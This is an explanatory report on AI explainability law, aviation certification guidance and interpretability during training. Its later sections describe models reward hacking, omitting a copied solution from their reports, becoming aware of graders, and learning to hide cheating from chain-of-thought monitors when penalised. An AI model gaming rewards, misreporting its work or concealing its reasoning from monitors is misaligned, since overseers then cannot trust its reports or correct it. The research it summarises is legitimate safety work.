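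It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but just before then the Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, including Article 13. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the European Parliament and Council neither amended nor postponed it. Read alone, it has therefore applied since August 2026.

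Two other provisions make this doubtful. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, but the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new dates only if the systems' designs change significantly afterwards. The bank is an operator, so on a literal reading it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 before December 2027. If it puts its network into service before then and never changes the design significantly, it may never owe one. A court might read the provisions differently, since the legislators could have postponed Article 86 explicitly and did not.

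Before the amendments passed, Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, said that a hiring system marketed before the deadline might stay outside the Act indefinitely (Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). The final text makes an exception for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

The European consumer organisation BEUC wants explanations under Article 86 to do more than the article plainly requires. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation should help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, so that they can complain to a regulator. It also wants deployers to offer explanations without being asked, and to give reasons if they refuse one. Linking explanations to complaints is a good idea, because a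 regulator that receives 500 complaints about one bank can look for a pattern that no complainant could see. But the hiring study suggests that an explanation of a single decision will seldom reveal bias, even to a careful reader, so regulators would have to compare decisions themselves.

### Who chooses the counterfactual?

The Court of Justice suggested that telling people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result might be enough to explain a credit profile. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, which states a change to the input that would have changed the output.

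Suppose the bank replaces its network with a simple score,

$$s = 2I-3M$$

where $I$ is annual income in units of €10,000 and $M$ is the number of missed payments. An applicant needs a score of at least 5. Someone with an income of €40,000 and two missed payments scores 8 − 6 = 2, so the bank refuses them. With one fewer missed payment they would have scored 8 − 3 = 5, and with an income of €55,000 they would have scored 11 − 6 = 5. Either change would have been enough, and both statements are completely faithful to the model.

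If the bank reports only one of them, it has to choose. A common approach, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell popularised in 2017, is to look for the smallest change that alters the outcome. But income and missed payments have different units, so the bank must first decide how to compare them. It could measure the size of a change as

$$d=\frac{\text{change in income}}{r}+\text{change in missed payments}$$

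where $r$ is the change in income that it considers as large as one missed payment. If $r$ is €10,000, the income change has size 1.5 and the payment change has size 1, so the bank reports the missed payment. If $r$ is €20,000, the income change has size 0.75 and the bank reports income. Nothing in the scoring model determines $r$.

The better choice depends on what the applicant wants to do. If one of the missed payments is a clerical error, the applicant can learn from "one fewer missed payment would have been enough" that the error decided the case and is worth disputing. If the applicant really missed both payments, the income target may be more useful for planning, although few people can raise their income by 37.5% at will. The target is reliable only if the bank keeps the same model and cut-off until the applicant reapplies.

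The bank's interests may differ from the applicant's. Applicants are more likely to dispute a missed payment than their own stated income, so a bank that wants fewer complaints has a reason to report income. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan warned in 2020 that explanations which highlight only some factors give decision-makers a lot of power over what people learn. With two inputs the bank can report both changes, but with 30 inputs it could change 435 different pairs together, so some selection is unavoidable.

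A regulator could limit this power by requiring the bank to set its selection rule before it sees the applications. One reasonable rule would be to report every recorded fact whose correction would by itself reverse the refusal, plus the easiest change the applicant could make within a year to reverse it. The bank would still have to define "easiest", but it couldn't adjust the definition to suit each case.

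Neither counterfactual includes the cut-off. The applicant would also have succeeded if the bank had required a score of 2 instead of 5, the cut-off a manager chose. An explanation limited to the applicant's own data can be enough to contest the decision, but it leaves out this choice, for which someone at the bank is answerable.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR's right, but its rules on credit are older and in some ways broader. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, generally give a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a decision. A lender that refuses credit must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The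 duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision, so a lender can't avoid it by having an officer approve each refusal.

| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | US credit rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Based on a listed high-risk system's output, with such effects and a harm that the person alleges | Refusals of credit, however the lender made them |
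| Who explains | The organisation that controls the data processing | The deployer | The lender |
| What they explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role and the decision's main elements | The specific principal reasons |
| Available now? | Yes | Doubtful before December 2027 | Yes |

A US notice can contain little detail. The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered, even if their connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can list "length of residence" without stating that the residence was too short. The applicant with two missed payments might therefore receive a notice that gives "income" as a reason and never learn that €55,000 would have been enough.

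In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, stated that a lender can't excuse a failure to give specific reasons by saying that its algorithm is too complicated to understand. A second circular in 2023 added that ticking the closest reason on a sample form is not enough if it isn't the real reason. The duty to give specific reasons doesn't depend on these circulars, which were guidance, because it comes from the statute and the regulation.

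US lenders also have some freedom to choose which reasons they report. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for a scoring system. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. Suppose people who only just passed the bank's test have an average income of €40,000, all applicants have an average income of €60,000, and both groups average one missed payment. The refused applicant has 8 points for income and −6 for missed payments.

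| Comparison group | Shortfall on income | Shortfall on missed payments | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just passed | 8 − 8 = 0 | −3 − (−6) = 3 | Missed payments |
| All applicants | 12 − 8 = 4 | −3 − (−6) = 3 | Income |

The bank could use either method, and an applicant told only the main reason could not know that the other method gives a different one.

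## Explainability for those who build a system and for those who operate it

The credit rules concern what a lender owes an applicant it refuses. In aviation, most of the people who need explanations are professionals, from the engineers who design a system to crash investigators. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts their needs into two kinds in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning (2024). The paper gives the clearest official account of how the demand for explanations changes over a model's lifecycle.

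*Development explainability* is for people who build, certify or investigate a system. They want to know how its inputs cause its outputs, where it performs badly, and why it made a particular error. *Operational explainability* is for people who work with the system while it runs, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. They want to anticipate what it will do and understand what it has just done. EASA groups accident investigators with engineers, although investigators work after the flight, because both want a very detailed view of the system's inner workings.

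### Nine objectives for engineers and investigators

EASA sets nine objectives for development explainability for the company seeking approval. Under the first two, the company lists everyone other than end users who needs explanations and states what each needs. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect bias that remains after training, and support the claim that the system has no unintended behaviours. The last of these is as hard to achieve here as in a safety case.

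The third objective is to choose and document the methods. EASA distinguishes explanations of the model as a whole from explanations of a single output. For image networks, its examples of whole-model explanations include pictures of the filters a network has learned and the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. Its examples of single-output explanations include saliency maps and local approximations such as LIME. A validator of the bank's network would need a whole-model explanation to learn whether living in a certain town ever lowers a score, and a single-output explanation to learn why a particular applicant scored badly. EASA calls its list of methods illustrative and expects research to change it.

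The next five objectives concern confidence and monitoring. The system should indicate how confident it is in each output, and it should check three things as it runs:

- whether its inputs stay within the *operational design domain*, the conditions for which the company guarantees performance;
- whether its outputs stay within the expected performance limits;
- whether its confidence stays high enough.

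It should also pass on the results of these checks for recording. EASA wants the input check to cover both range and distribution. Suppose 10% of a camera system's training images show dusk, but 60% of the images from a new airport do. Each image may be bright enough to fall within the permitted range, but the mix has changed, so the company's performance figures may no longer hold. Detecting such a shift takes data from many flights, whereas a single flight can reveal an input outside the range.

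A system could meet all five of these objectives without anyone learning why it produced an output, so in the terms adopted earlier they are closer to transparency than to explainability. They may still protect passengers better than a saliency map would, because they can reveal that the system is operating outside the conditions it was tested in.

The ninth objective is to record whatever people will need to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. EASA intends the record to help airlines monitor whether their crews use the system safely, the company check whether the system still behaves as expected, and official investigators reconstruct accidents to prevent more of them. For the investigators, the record should contain the sequence of inputs and outputs and show when cooperation between crew and system broke down. That may require recording voices or capturing images of the crew's controls,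 and on an aircraft the storage has to survive a crash.

EASA does not ask for a record of activations, and investigators can usually manage without one. If they have the exact inputs and an archived copy of the model, they can rerun the model and recompute the activations. They can't do this from the outputs alone.

### What a pilot needs from an explanation

The need for operational explanations depends on how much authority the system has. EASA divides systems into levels on this basis.

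| Level | What the system does | Explanation the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps the user gather or analyse information | No more than existing equipment provides |
| 1B | Helps the user decide, for example by suggesting a diversion route | Enough to use the suggestion in a decision |
| 2A | Carries out assigned tasks under the user's oversight | Enough to cooperate with it |
| 2B | Shares goals and strategies with the user, like a virtual co-pilot | Enough to negotiate with it |
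| 3A | Acts without permanent oversight | Enough to override it when needed |
| 3B | Acts with no user at all | None |

The need for operational explainability grows as the system gains authority, then disappears when the system no longer has a user. EASA expects development explainability to be necessary at every level from 1 to 3. On a fully autonomous aircraft, people would therefore depend entirely on development explainability to understand why the system acts as it does.

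EASA proposes five attributes so that certifiers can assess operational explainability. *Understandability* means users perceive the explanation correctly, grasp it in the context of their task, and can act on it. *Relevance* means they can use it to judge whether the system's decision was appropriate. A relevant explanation might give the system's goal, the factors it weighed, a trade-off it made between cost and risk, or the source of its data. EASA gives the example of two pilots who need to be sure they are using the same source of weather information.

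The *level of abstraction* is how much detail an explanation gives. Novices may want more detail than experts, and everyone wants less in an emergency, when no one would read a long explanation. EASA adds that users who trust a system may accept less detail, while users who don't may ask for more. This is plausible, but using it as a design rule is risky, because a pilot who trusts the system too much would then see the least of the information that might correct the mistake.

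*Timeliness* covers when the explanation arrives. If the system is about to lower the undercarriage, which affects how the aircraft flies, the crew should know beforehand. In an emergency, the explanation may have to come afterwards. Pilots can also learn in training how the system works and use that knowledge to interpret its actions in flight, which EASA calls *latent explainability*. This takes no reading time in the cockpit, but a software update could make what they learned out of date.

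EASA gives the least guidance on *validity*, the attribute closest to faithfulness. In a single-sentence objective, it asks the company to ensure that the explanation is valid, but it suggests no way to show this. An explanation could have the other four attributes without being valid, and experiments with users would not reveal this, because testing validity requires comparing the explanation with the model.

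### A camera that finds the runway

EASA applies some of these objectives to a landing aid from the company Daedalean. The aid guides small aircraft onto hard-surface runways in daylight and good visibility, with a forward-looking camera as its only external sensor. A neural network finds the runway and its corners in the image. Conventional software then computes the aircraft's position relative to the runway and how far it is from the correct approach path.

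Daedalean used saliency maps to look for shortcuts, such as reliance on objects beside the runway or on markings that other runways lack. The experiments by Adebayo and colleagues suggest that such maps can miss a shortcut nobody suspects, so finding none in the maps would be weak evidence that the network uses none. Daedalean's test images were a better safeguard because they included runways that were not in the training set. A network that relied on a hangar next to one runway should do worse at airports it had never seen. The maps could then help identify the object responsible.

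The aid records its inputs and outputs in real time, along with readings from other sensors. If storage is short, the aid in EASA's example may record only the outputs, or only the moments when the sensors disagree or uncertainty is high. This seems to be a mistake, because if the network were confidently wrong and no other sensor contradicted it, investigators might have no image to run through the archived model. Under EASA's own guidance for accident investigation, the recording should include the sequence of inputs as well as outputs.

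The prototype shows the pilot an enlarged picture of the runway with the corners the network has found. The pilot can compare the corners with the runway in the picture, and if they are in the right place, the guidance should be accurate. EASA classes the aid as Level 1A, so it does not need a dedicated explanation, but the picture does well on all five attributes. It is easy to understand, directly relevant to whether the pilot should follow the guidance, low in detail, and available throughout the approach.

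The display is also valid, because it shows the same corners that the software uses to compute the guidance, rather than an explanation that a second program generated afterwards. It doesn't explain why the network put the corners there, which an engineer would want to know but a pilot doesn't need to. Its main weakness is probably precision, since corners drawn on a taxiway would be obvious but a small displacement might not be visible on the screen.

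EASA credits the display's validity to something else, namely the aid's estimates of its own uncertainty. The aid estimates *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the network has learned. One common way to estimate both is to train $M$ networks and have each predict a value $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. The total variance is then

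$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sigma_m^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average prediction. The first term is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. If three networks put the aircraft 1, 2 and 3 metres above the approach path, each with a variance of 1, the two parts are 1 and 0.67. More training data would tend to reduce the second but not the first.

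Such figures help a pilot decide how much to rely on the guidance. They are not evidence that an explanation is valid, because a system can estimate its uncertainty well while displaying false reasons. The landing aid would pass a proper test of validity, but another system could meet the objective in the same way and fail that test.

The aid disables its outputs when the uncertainty is too high or the image is too unlike the training data. The pilot can then land without it, because the aid works only when pilots can see the runway themselves.

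### Confidence in the learning process comes first

EASA treats confidence in a model as a precondition for explainability, whereas people who call for interpretability often hope that understanding a model will give them confidence in it. EASA writes that "AI explainability is impractical" without the confidence gained from *learning assurance*, which it requires. Learning assurance is a planned set of activities to show that the company has found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the system meets its requirements and copes with new data. These activities cover selecting and labelling data, training, testing on separate data, and checking that the finished software still behaves like the trained model.

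This order makes sense for pilots, because a pilot who looks at the corners on the display is relying on engineers to have already shown that accurate corners lead to accurate guidance. Without that evidence, the picture would reassure pilots without helping them judge whether the guidance is accurate.

The precondition is less convincing for engineers, who often examine a model because they don't yet have confidence in it. Researchers found the asthma rule by reading a model rather than testing it. EASA partly allows for this, since it expects explanation methods to support learning assurance by detecting bias and unintended behaviour. It also concedes that learning assurance may leave complex models such as neural networks insufficiently transparent. The precondition is best read as letting a company use explanations to improve its evidence about data and testing, but not offer them in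 place of that evidence.

EASA also limits which parts of a system may use machine learning, however explainable it is. Aviation engineers give each part an assurance level based on how severe the effects of its failure could be, and for aircraft the most critical level is A. EASA said in Issue 02 that it would initially accept no machine learning components that contain items at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, where the training data have no labels, it would accept only level D. Its reasons were that there was little operational experience with the guidance and that nobody had yet worked out how to meet some of the harder objectives at the highest levels.

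The argument for interpretability is strongest for the most critical functions, where testing can't show that failures are rare enough. EASA responded by keeping machine learning out of those functions until people had more experience with it, rather than allowing it when companies could explain their models well enough.

EASA accepts that a company may not always be able to open the "black box". For less critical functions, the company can then make up for partial coverage of the explainability and learning assurance objectives with other protection, such as a monitor that hands over to a conventional backup system, but it can't make up for gaps in the safety assessment this way. So although EASA calls explainability a key property that any safety-related AI system should have, its guidance treats it as one source of confidence among several.

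### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Issue 02 gave companies guidance on what EASA might expect. In November 2025 the agency began to turn it into regulation with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes the notice as detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the proposed framework covers explainability, applies to every aviation sector, and classifies systems by their authority and their effect on safety. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that a second notice, planned for 2026, would build the framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

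The scope of explainability may also change. In a slide in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller suggests moving interaction with AI from the ethics objectives to the explainability objectives. The relevant ethics objective in Issue 02 is to make users aware that they are dealing with an AI system. This information is useful but does not explain how the system reached a result, so the move would widen a category that already includes confidence and monitoring.

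In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds coverage of reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, whose users may be remote or absent. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, reports that EASA has kept the division between development and operational explainability.

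Two of the changes that mefby describes could affect who gets an explanation. One is *delegated oversight*, in which an independent system keeps watch instead of a person. Clarity and level of abstraction matter much less to a machine than to a pilot, so it would probably rely on the confidence and monitoring signals instead of reasons. The other is a *net safety benefit*, which would let a system's required assurance level drop by one if the system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic kinds of failure. In Issue 02, EASA ruled out reducing the assurance level of any item within a machine learning component. It also expected to scale development explainability mainly by criticality, so a lower assurance level could mean that a company has to explain less.

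How companies should meet the objectives is still partly undecided. EASA expects industry standards to help. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of slides from the open-source safety project ELISA, lists the main standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for publication at the end of 2026. In a paper for aviation directors in the Asia-Pacific region, EASA (2026) advises regulators to ask what expertise and access they need, what they can review directly, and what may need independent assessment. These questions are especially sensible for development explainability, because a certifier who can't examine a model has to accept the company's explanation of it.

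### Lifecycles outside aviation

The ISO/IEC specification divides the lifecycle more finely than EASA's two kinds do. For development, evaluation and deployment, it also separates work on the explanation software from the use of explanations at that stage. During evaluation, for example, the bank would have to test whether its attribution software works well, and separately use the attributions to look for faults in the network. This helps with the problem EASA leaves open under validity, because validators who skip the test may be misled by the attributions.

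Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, uses a simpler lifecycle in its Guideline E-23 on model risk. The guideline covers AI models and takes effect in May 2027. The table matches the guideline's lifecycle stages with those of ISO/IEC and lists the kind of explainability that seems to matter most at each.

| ISO/IEC | Guideline E-23 | Main kind of explainability |
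|---|---|---|
| Inception; design and development | Design | Development |
| Verification and validation | Review | Development |
| Deployment | Deployment | Operational |
| Operation and monitoring; continuous validation; re-evaluation | Monitoring | Both |
| Retirement | Decommissioning | Development, if someone later investigates a past decision |

Neither list has a separate stage for investigating incidents, which EASA treats as a main reason to record data. But ISO/IEC include the "AI subject", the person a system's decision affects, among those with an interest in explanations, while none of EASA's four groups includes passengers. Leaving them out is reasonable in aviation, since a passenger can't do much with an explanation during a landing. In the bank's case, however, EASA's division covers the validators and loan officers but leaves out the applicant, who neither builds the system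 nor works with it but may still have a legal right to reasons for the decision.

The table below compares the two kinds of explainability and adds the bank's staff to EASA's audiences. Its tests of success go beyond EASA's objectives, because a company could meet most of those objectives by documenting a method or designing a display, without showing that anyone made better decisions as a result.

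| | Development explainability | Operational explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators; the bank's validators | Pilots and air traffic controllers; the bank's loan officers |
| Object explained | The whole model, and single outputs that may reveal a fault | One output or action, in the context of a task |
| Access | Weights, activations, training data, test results and operational records | A display, instructions and prior training |
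| Time available | Usually days to months | Seconds in an emergency, longer in training or on request |
| Test of success | They find real faults and correctly predict how the model will behave in new cases | They follow good outputs and reject bad ones in time |
| Remedy | Correct the data or the model, narrow its permitted use, or refuse approval | Ignore or override the output, switch the system off, or use a backup |

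## Interpretability during training

Engineers who study a model during training have more ways to fix the faults they find than anyone who studies it later. They can remove bad examples from the data, change what training rewards, or go back to a copy saved before the fault appeared. They also have access to every weight, activation and training example, which outside certifiers rarely get. The main difficulty is that the model keeps changing, so a probe that was accurate on last week's copy may give wrong results on this week's.

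Developers train a large language model in two broad phases. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In *post-training*, developers turn it into an assistant, partly by *fine-tuning* it on example answers and partly by *reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, called an *episode*, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

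Interpretability can help developers diagnose a fault, or prevent it by selecting data and adjusting training. The output of an interpretability tool can also serve as a training signal, which is controversial because training on that output may make the tool unreliable.

### How bad car advice corrupts a whole model

Suppose the bank fine-tunes the model behind its payments agent on 6,000 samples of old code, many of which have security holes. This could affect more than the code the agent writes. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*.

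Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with incorrect advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. To find out why, they compared the model's activations before and after the training:

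1. They ran a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on both versions as these answered 44 test prompts, and picked 1,000 features whose average activation had risen.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o along each of these features to see which ones made it misbehave.
3. They kept the ten with the strongest effect, and found that steering the corrupted models the other way reduced their misbehaviour.
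4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly.

The most powerful feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Several of the others responded to sarcasm. This suggests that the model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pre-training, including people who give terrible advice. Fine-tuning on terrible advice strengthens those characters because they fit the examples, and the model takes on their other vices too.

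Reinforcement learning produced the same effect in another model, o3-mini, when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than thousands of written answers, so the model probably didn't learn its bad character from scratch. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides more direct evidence by extracting the relevant directions before any bad training and comparing their effects with those of random directions.

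For developers, the most useful result may be an early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect examples. Their tests detected misalignment when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the toxic persona feature had already risen substantially at 5%. The models trained on 5% bad data may have been harmless, in which case the rise indicated what more bad data would do rather than a hidden fault. The feature also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests found that it had become more deceptive, so the feature pointed to a problem that the main test missed.

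Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and cut its misalignment score to 0.1% with only 35 steps of training on correct code, using four examples per step. Training on correct health advice instead cut the score to 0.5%, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than training on correct code did. The health advice seems to have done more to stop the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects than to stop the model from writing insecure code.

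Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, had prompts that triggered it, and were comparing two versions of the model separated by short, narrow training. When they repeated the first step using only the training data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, so someone reading the list might have noticed them. But the second step requires a measure of the misbehaviour, and they don't know how well the method would work on a fault that nobody had identified.

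### When the model represents its grader

Anthropic used similar tools during full-scale training of the model behind Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which have the same weights but different safeguards (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Probes for dishonesty, cheating, emotions and other concerns ran on every transcript during most of post-training, and researchers reviewed the most worrying cases.

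Some alarms went off for reasons nobody had planned. A probe for boredom flagged an episode in which the model found a finished solution in a code repository's history, used it, and didn't mention it in its final report. The task had no rule against this. To interpret such episodes, Anthropic used a *natural language autoencoder*, which translates an activation into a short description. Where the model justified its choice, the description included "reasoning that must appear as 'good engineering practice'". Anthropic warns that this tool can make things up, and that its descriptions show which concepts the model associates with a situation, not necessarily what it is reasoning about.

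Anthropic also found *grader awareness*, meaning internal representations of being graded. To measure it in coding tasks, researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's text in each episode and translated the activations at those tokens. They then had a Claude model judge whether the episode showed awareness that the text didn't mention. "Nominal" awareness only registered that a grader existed, while "exploitative" awareness involved thinking about how to satisfy it. The consultancy blog post Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) gives these approximate shares from the system card:

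| Coding transcripts | Any unspoken grader awareness | Exploitative |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks with a high risk of exploiting the grader | 24% | 6% |
| Training tasks with a low risk | 3% | 0.5% |
| Real use | 3% | Not given |

The smaller figures could be mostly false positives. If the tool produced a false mention of a grader at one token in 1,500, about 3% of episodes would contain at least one among their 50 sampled tokens, although the second judgement should remove some of these. The 24% may be too low, because a sample of 50 tokens would miss awareness 36% of the time if it appeared at only 2% of an episode's tokens. The difference between high-risk and low-risk tasks is more reliable than the individual figures.

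Probes also support the finding. Anthropic built them by comparing activations on sentences such as "The Assistant is writing code:" with activations on versions that added that the code would be graded. The probes gave higher readings on the high-risk tasks and, within those tasks, on the episodes already judged aware. Grader awareness also rose during training. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes, so developers relying on it would have underestimated the problem. Sparse autoencoders didn't detect grader awareness, perhaps because the concept is too complex for a single feature.

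Researchers then steered the model away from grader awareness. It became less likely to label minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, or announce that it had followed instructions, and its reward on the high-risk tasks fell. The steering results are better evidence than the percentages that the representation affects behaviour, but steering mostly changed how the model presented its work and changed the code little. Awareness wasn't the only cause of these habits. When researchers rewrote the training prompts to look more like real use, the habits became less common while awareness fell only modestly.

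Anthropic doesn't consider the results a cause for concern about the model's alignment. That seems reasonable for these habits, but the results don't show whether grader awareness makes a model more willing to cheat. Anthropic describes a direct test, which is to steer the model towards awareness and see whether it cheats more, but does not report having run it. The shares also may not apply to the model Anthropic released, because the analysis used a version that differed from it in important ways.

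### Persona vectors

Wang and colleagues searched for whatever had changed in a corrupted model. Developers who know which trait they want to avoid can start from the trait instead. Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a way to do this in 2025, using what they called *persona vectors*. To make one for sycophancy, for example:

1. A researcher describes the trait in ordinary language.
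2. A language model writes pairs of opposing instructions, such as "agree with whatever the user says" and "correct the user's mistakes", along with questions likely to reveal the difference.
3. The model under study answers the questions under both sets of instructions. A judge discards answers that don't match their instructions.
4. The researcher averages the activations for each group of answers and subtracts one average from the other:

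$$v=\bar a_{\text{trait}}-\bar a_{\text{no trait}}$$

The vector $v$ is much like the direction that Karvonen and Marks computed for race and gender, except that the examples come from a description of the trait. Developers can then measure how far the model's activations move along $v$ during training. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on various datasets. The further a model moved along a trait's vector, the more strongly it tended to show that trait afterwards, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. But vectors for other traits also gave correlations of 0.34 to 0.86, so a rising measurement may mean that the model is getting worse in some related way.

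**Selecting data.** The same vector can help find harmful training examples before they do any damage. For each prompt $x_i$, the developer compares the answer in the training data, $y_i$, with the answer the model would have given by itself, $\hat y_i$:

$$\Delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,\hat y_i)\big)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $a$ is the average activation over an answer. If the answers in a dataset average 3 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own answers average 1, then $\Delta$ is 2, and training on the dataset will probably make the model more sycophantic. If both average 3, then $\Delta$ is 0, and the dataset doesn't push the model toward sycophancy, however flattering its answers are. In real chat data, the method found examples that a language model filter had missed. In some of them, the request was vague and the answer filled in missing details,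 which encouraged the model to invent things.

Screening training data with a vector is most useful when the bad examples are hard to spot. Chen and colleagues found that training on flawed mathematics could make a model more malicious, and Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. A reviewer checking only for malicious content would approve both the flawed mathematics and the subtly wrong advice. However, a developer who can check the facts would catch the errors without a vector.

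Developers can also suppress a trait in a finished model by subtracting the trait's vector from the model's activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, presents this as a possible remedy for unwanted changes from fine-tuning. It worked in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but it could lower the model's scores on the MMLU knowledge test.

*Preventative steering* adds the vector for an unwanted trait while the model trains and stops adding it afterwards. Suppose that fitting some bad data requires a sycophancy level of 3 and the model starts at 0. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights change to produce the 3. If the developer adds a vector that supplies the 3, the weights can fit the data without becoming more sycophantic, and the level returns to about 0 once the vector is removed. This method limited the unwanted traits and preserved MMLU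 scores better than subtracting the vector after training.

A vector may represent more than the trait it is named after, so adding it could also stop the model from learning something useful, and a knowledge test might not reveal the loss. The developer also has to name the trait in advance. The textbook describes later work that combined ten vectors, one for each end of five standard personality dimensions. This covers more traits, but it still misses any that nobody has thought to describe.

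### Penalising what a detector finds

Developers can use a probe that detects cheating to reduce a model's reward whenever the probe raises an alarm. The model can then avoid the penalty either by cheating less or by becoming harder to catch, and its reward is the same in both cases.

Suppose an honest attempt at a task earns 0.6 on average and a cheating attempt earns 1. The developers subtract 0.8 if a detector flags the attempt. The detector always catches cheating that the model describes openly in its chain of thought, and catches silent cheating with probability $q$. The average rewards are then

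$$\text{honest: }0.6\qquad \text{open cheating: }1-0.8=0.2\qquad \text{silent cheating: }1-0.8q$$

If $q$ is below 0.5, silent cheating earns the most, so training favours it. More generally, if cheating gains $g$ and the penalty is $\lambda$, honesty earns more only when

$$\lambda q>g$$

The relevant $q$ is the one for the best-hidden cheating the model can find. A larger penalty discourages a given kind of cheating, but it also increases the advantage of finding one that is harder to detect, and it punishes honest attempts more severely when the detector wrongly flags them. Without a penalty, open and hidden cheating would earn the same reward, so training would not tend to replace one with the other.

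In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model that read another model's chain of thought was much better at catching cheating on coding tasks than one that saw only its actions and outputs. They then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. A little of this training helped, but with more of it the model kept cheating and stopped writing down its intentions. Mowshowitz argued from this result in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should never train on a technique they use to find out whether a model is misbehaving.

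Google later made this mistake by accident. In one training run, a penalty for cheating also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent over the run, but features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. At the start, 11.2% of cheating was silent, and by the end 36.4% was. (Some accounts of the run refer to the cheating as "shortcuts", but it is different from relying on a misleading cue in the data.)

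If the 26% is a fair measure of the increase in cheating, there were 126 cases at the end for every 100 at the start. Cases the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. Anyone who tracked only the wording would have thought cheating was falling fast.

This was a small run, not part of any production model, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. But in a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Dragan and Popa (2026) use this case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

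It is hard to entirely avoid exposing a model's written reasoning to its training signal by accident. Anthropic reports that technical errors did this in a small fraction of episodes for Mythos 5. It judges that the model's reasoning is probably harder to monitor than that of recent Claude Opus models, but about as easy as that of Mythos Preview, or slightly easier. This comparison can't show how much of the difference the errors caused.

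### The case for training on internal signals

The experiments at OpenAI and Google penalised written reasoning, which a model can change without changing its behaviour. Activations may be harder to disguise, because the model needs some of them to produce that behaviour. Several researchers have therefore trained on a model's internal signals and reported benefits.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes on activations to find claims that a language model had probably invented. They then trained the model to correct such claims through reinforcement learning, using readings from the model's features as the reward. The resulting version of Gemma 3 12B was 58% less likely to hallucinate, with no loss on standard benchmarks.

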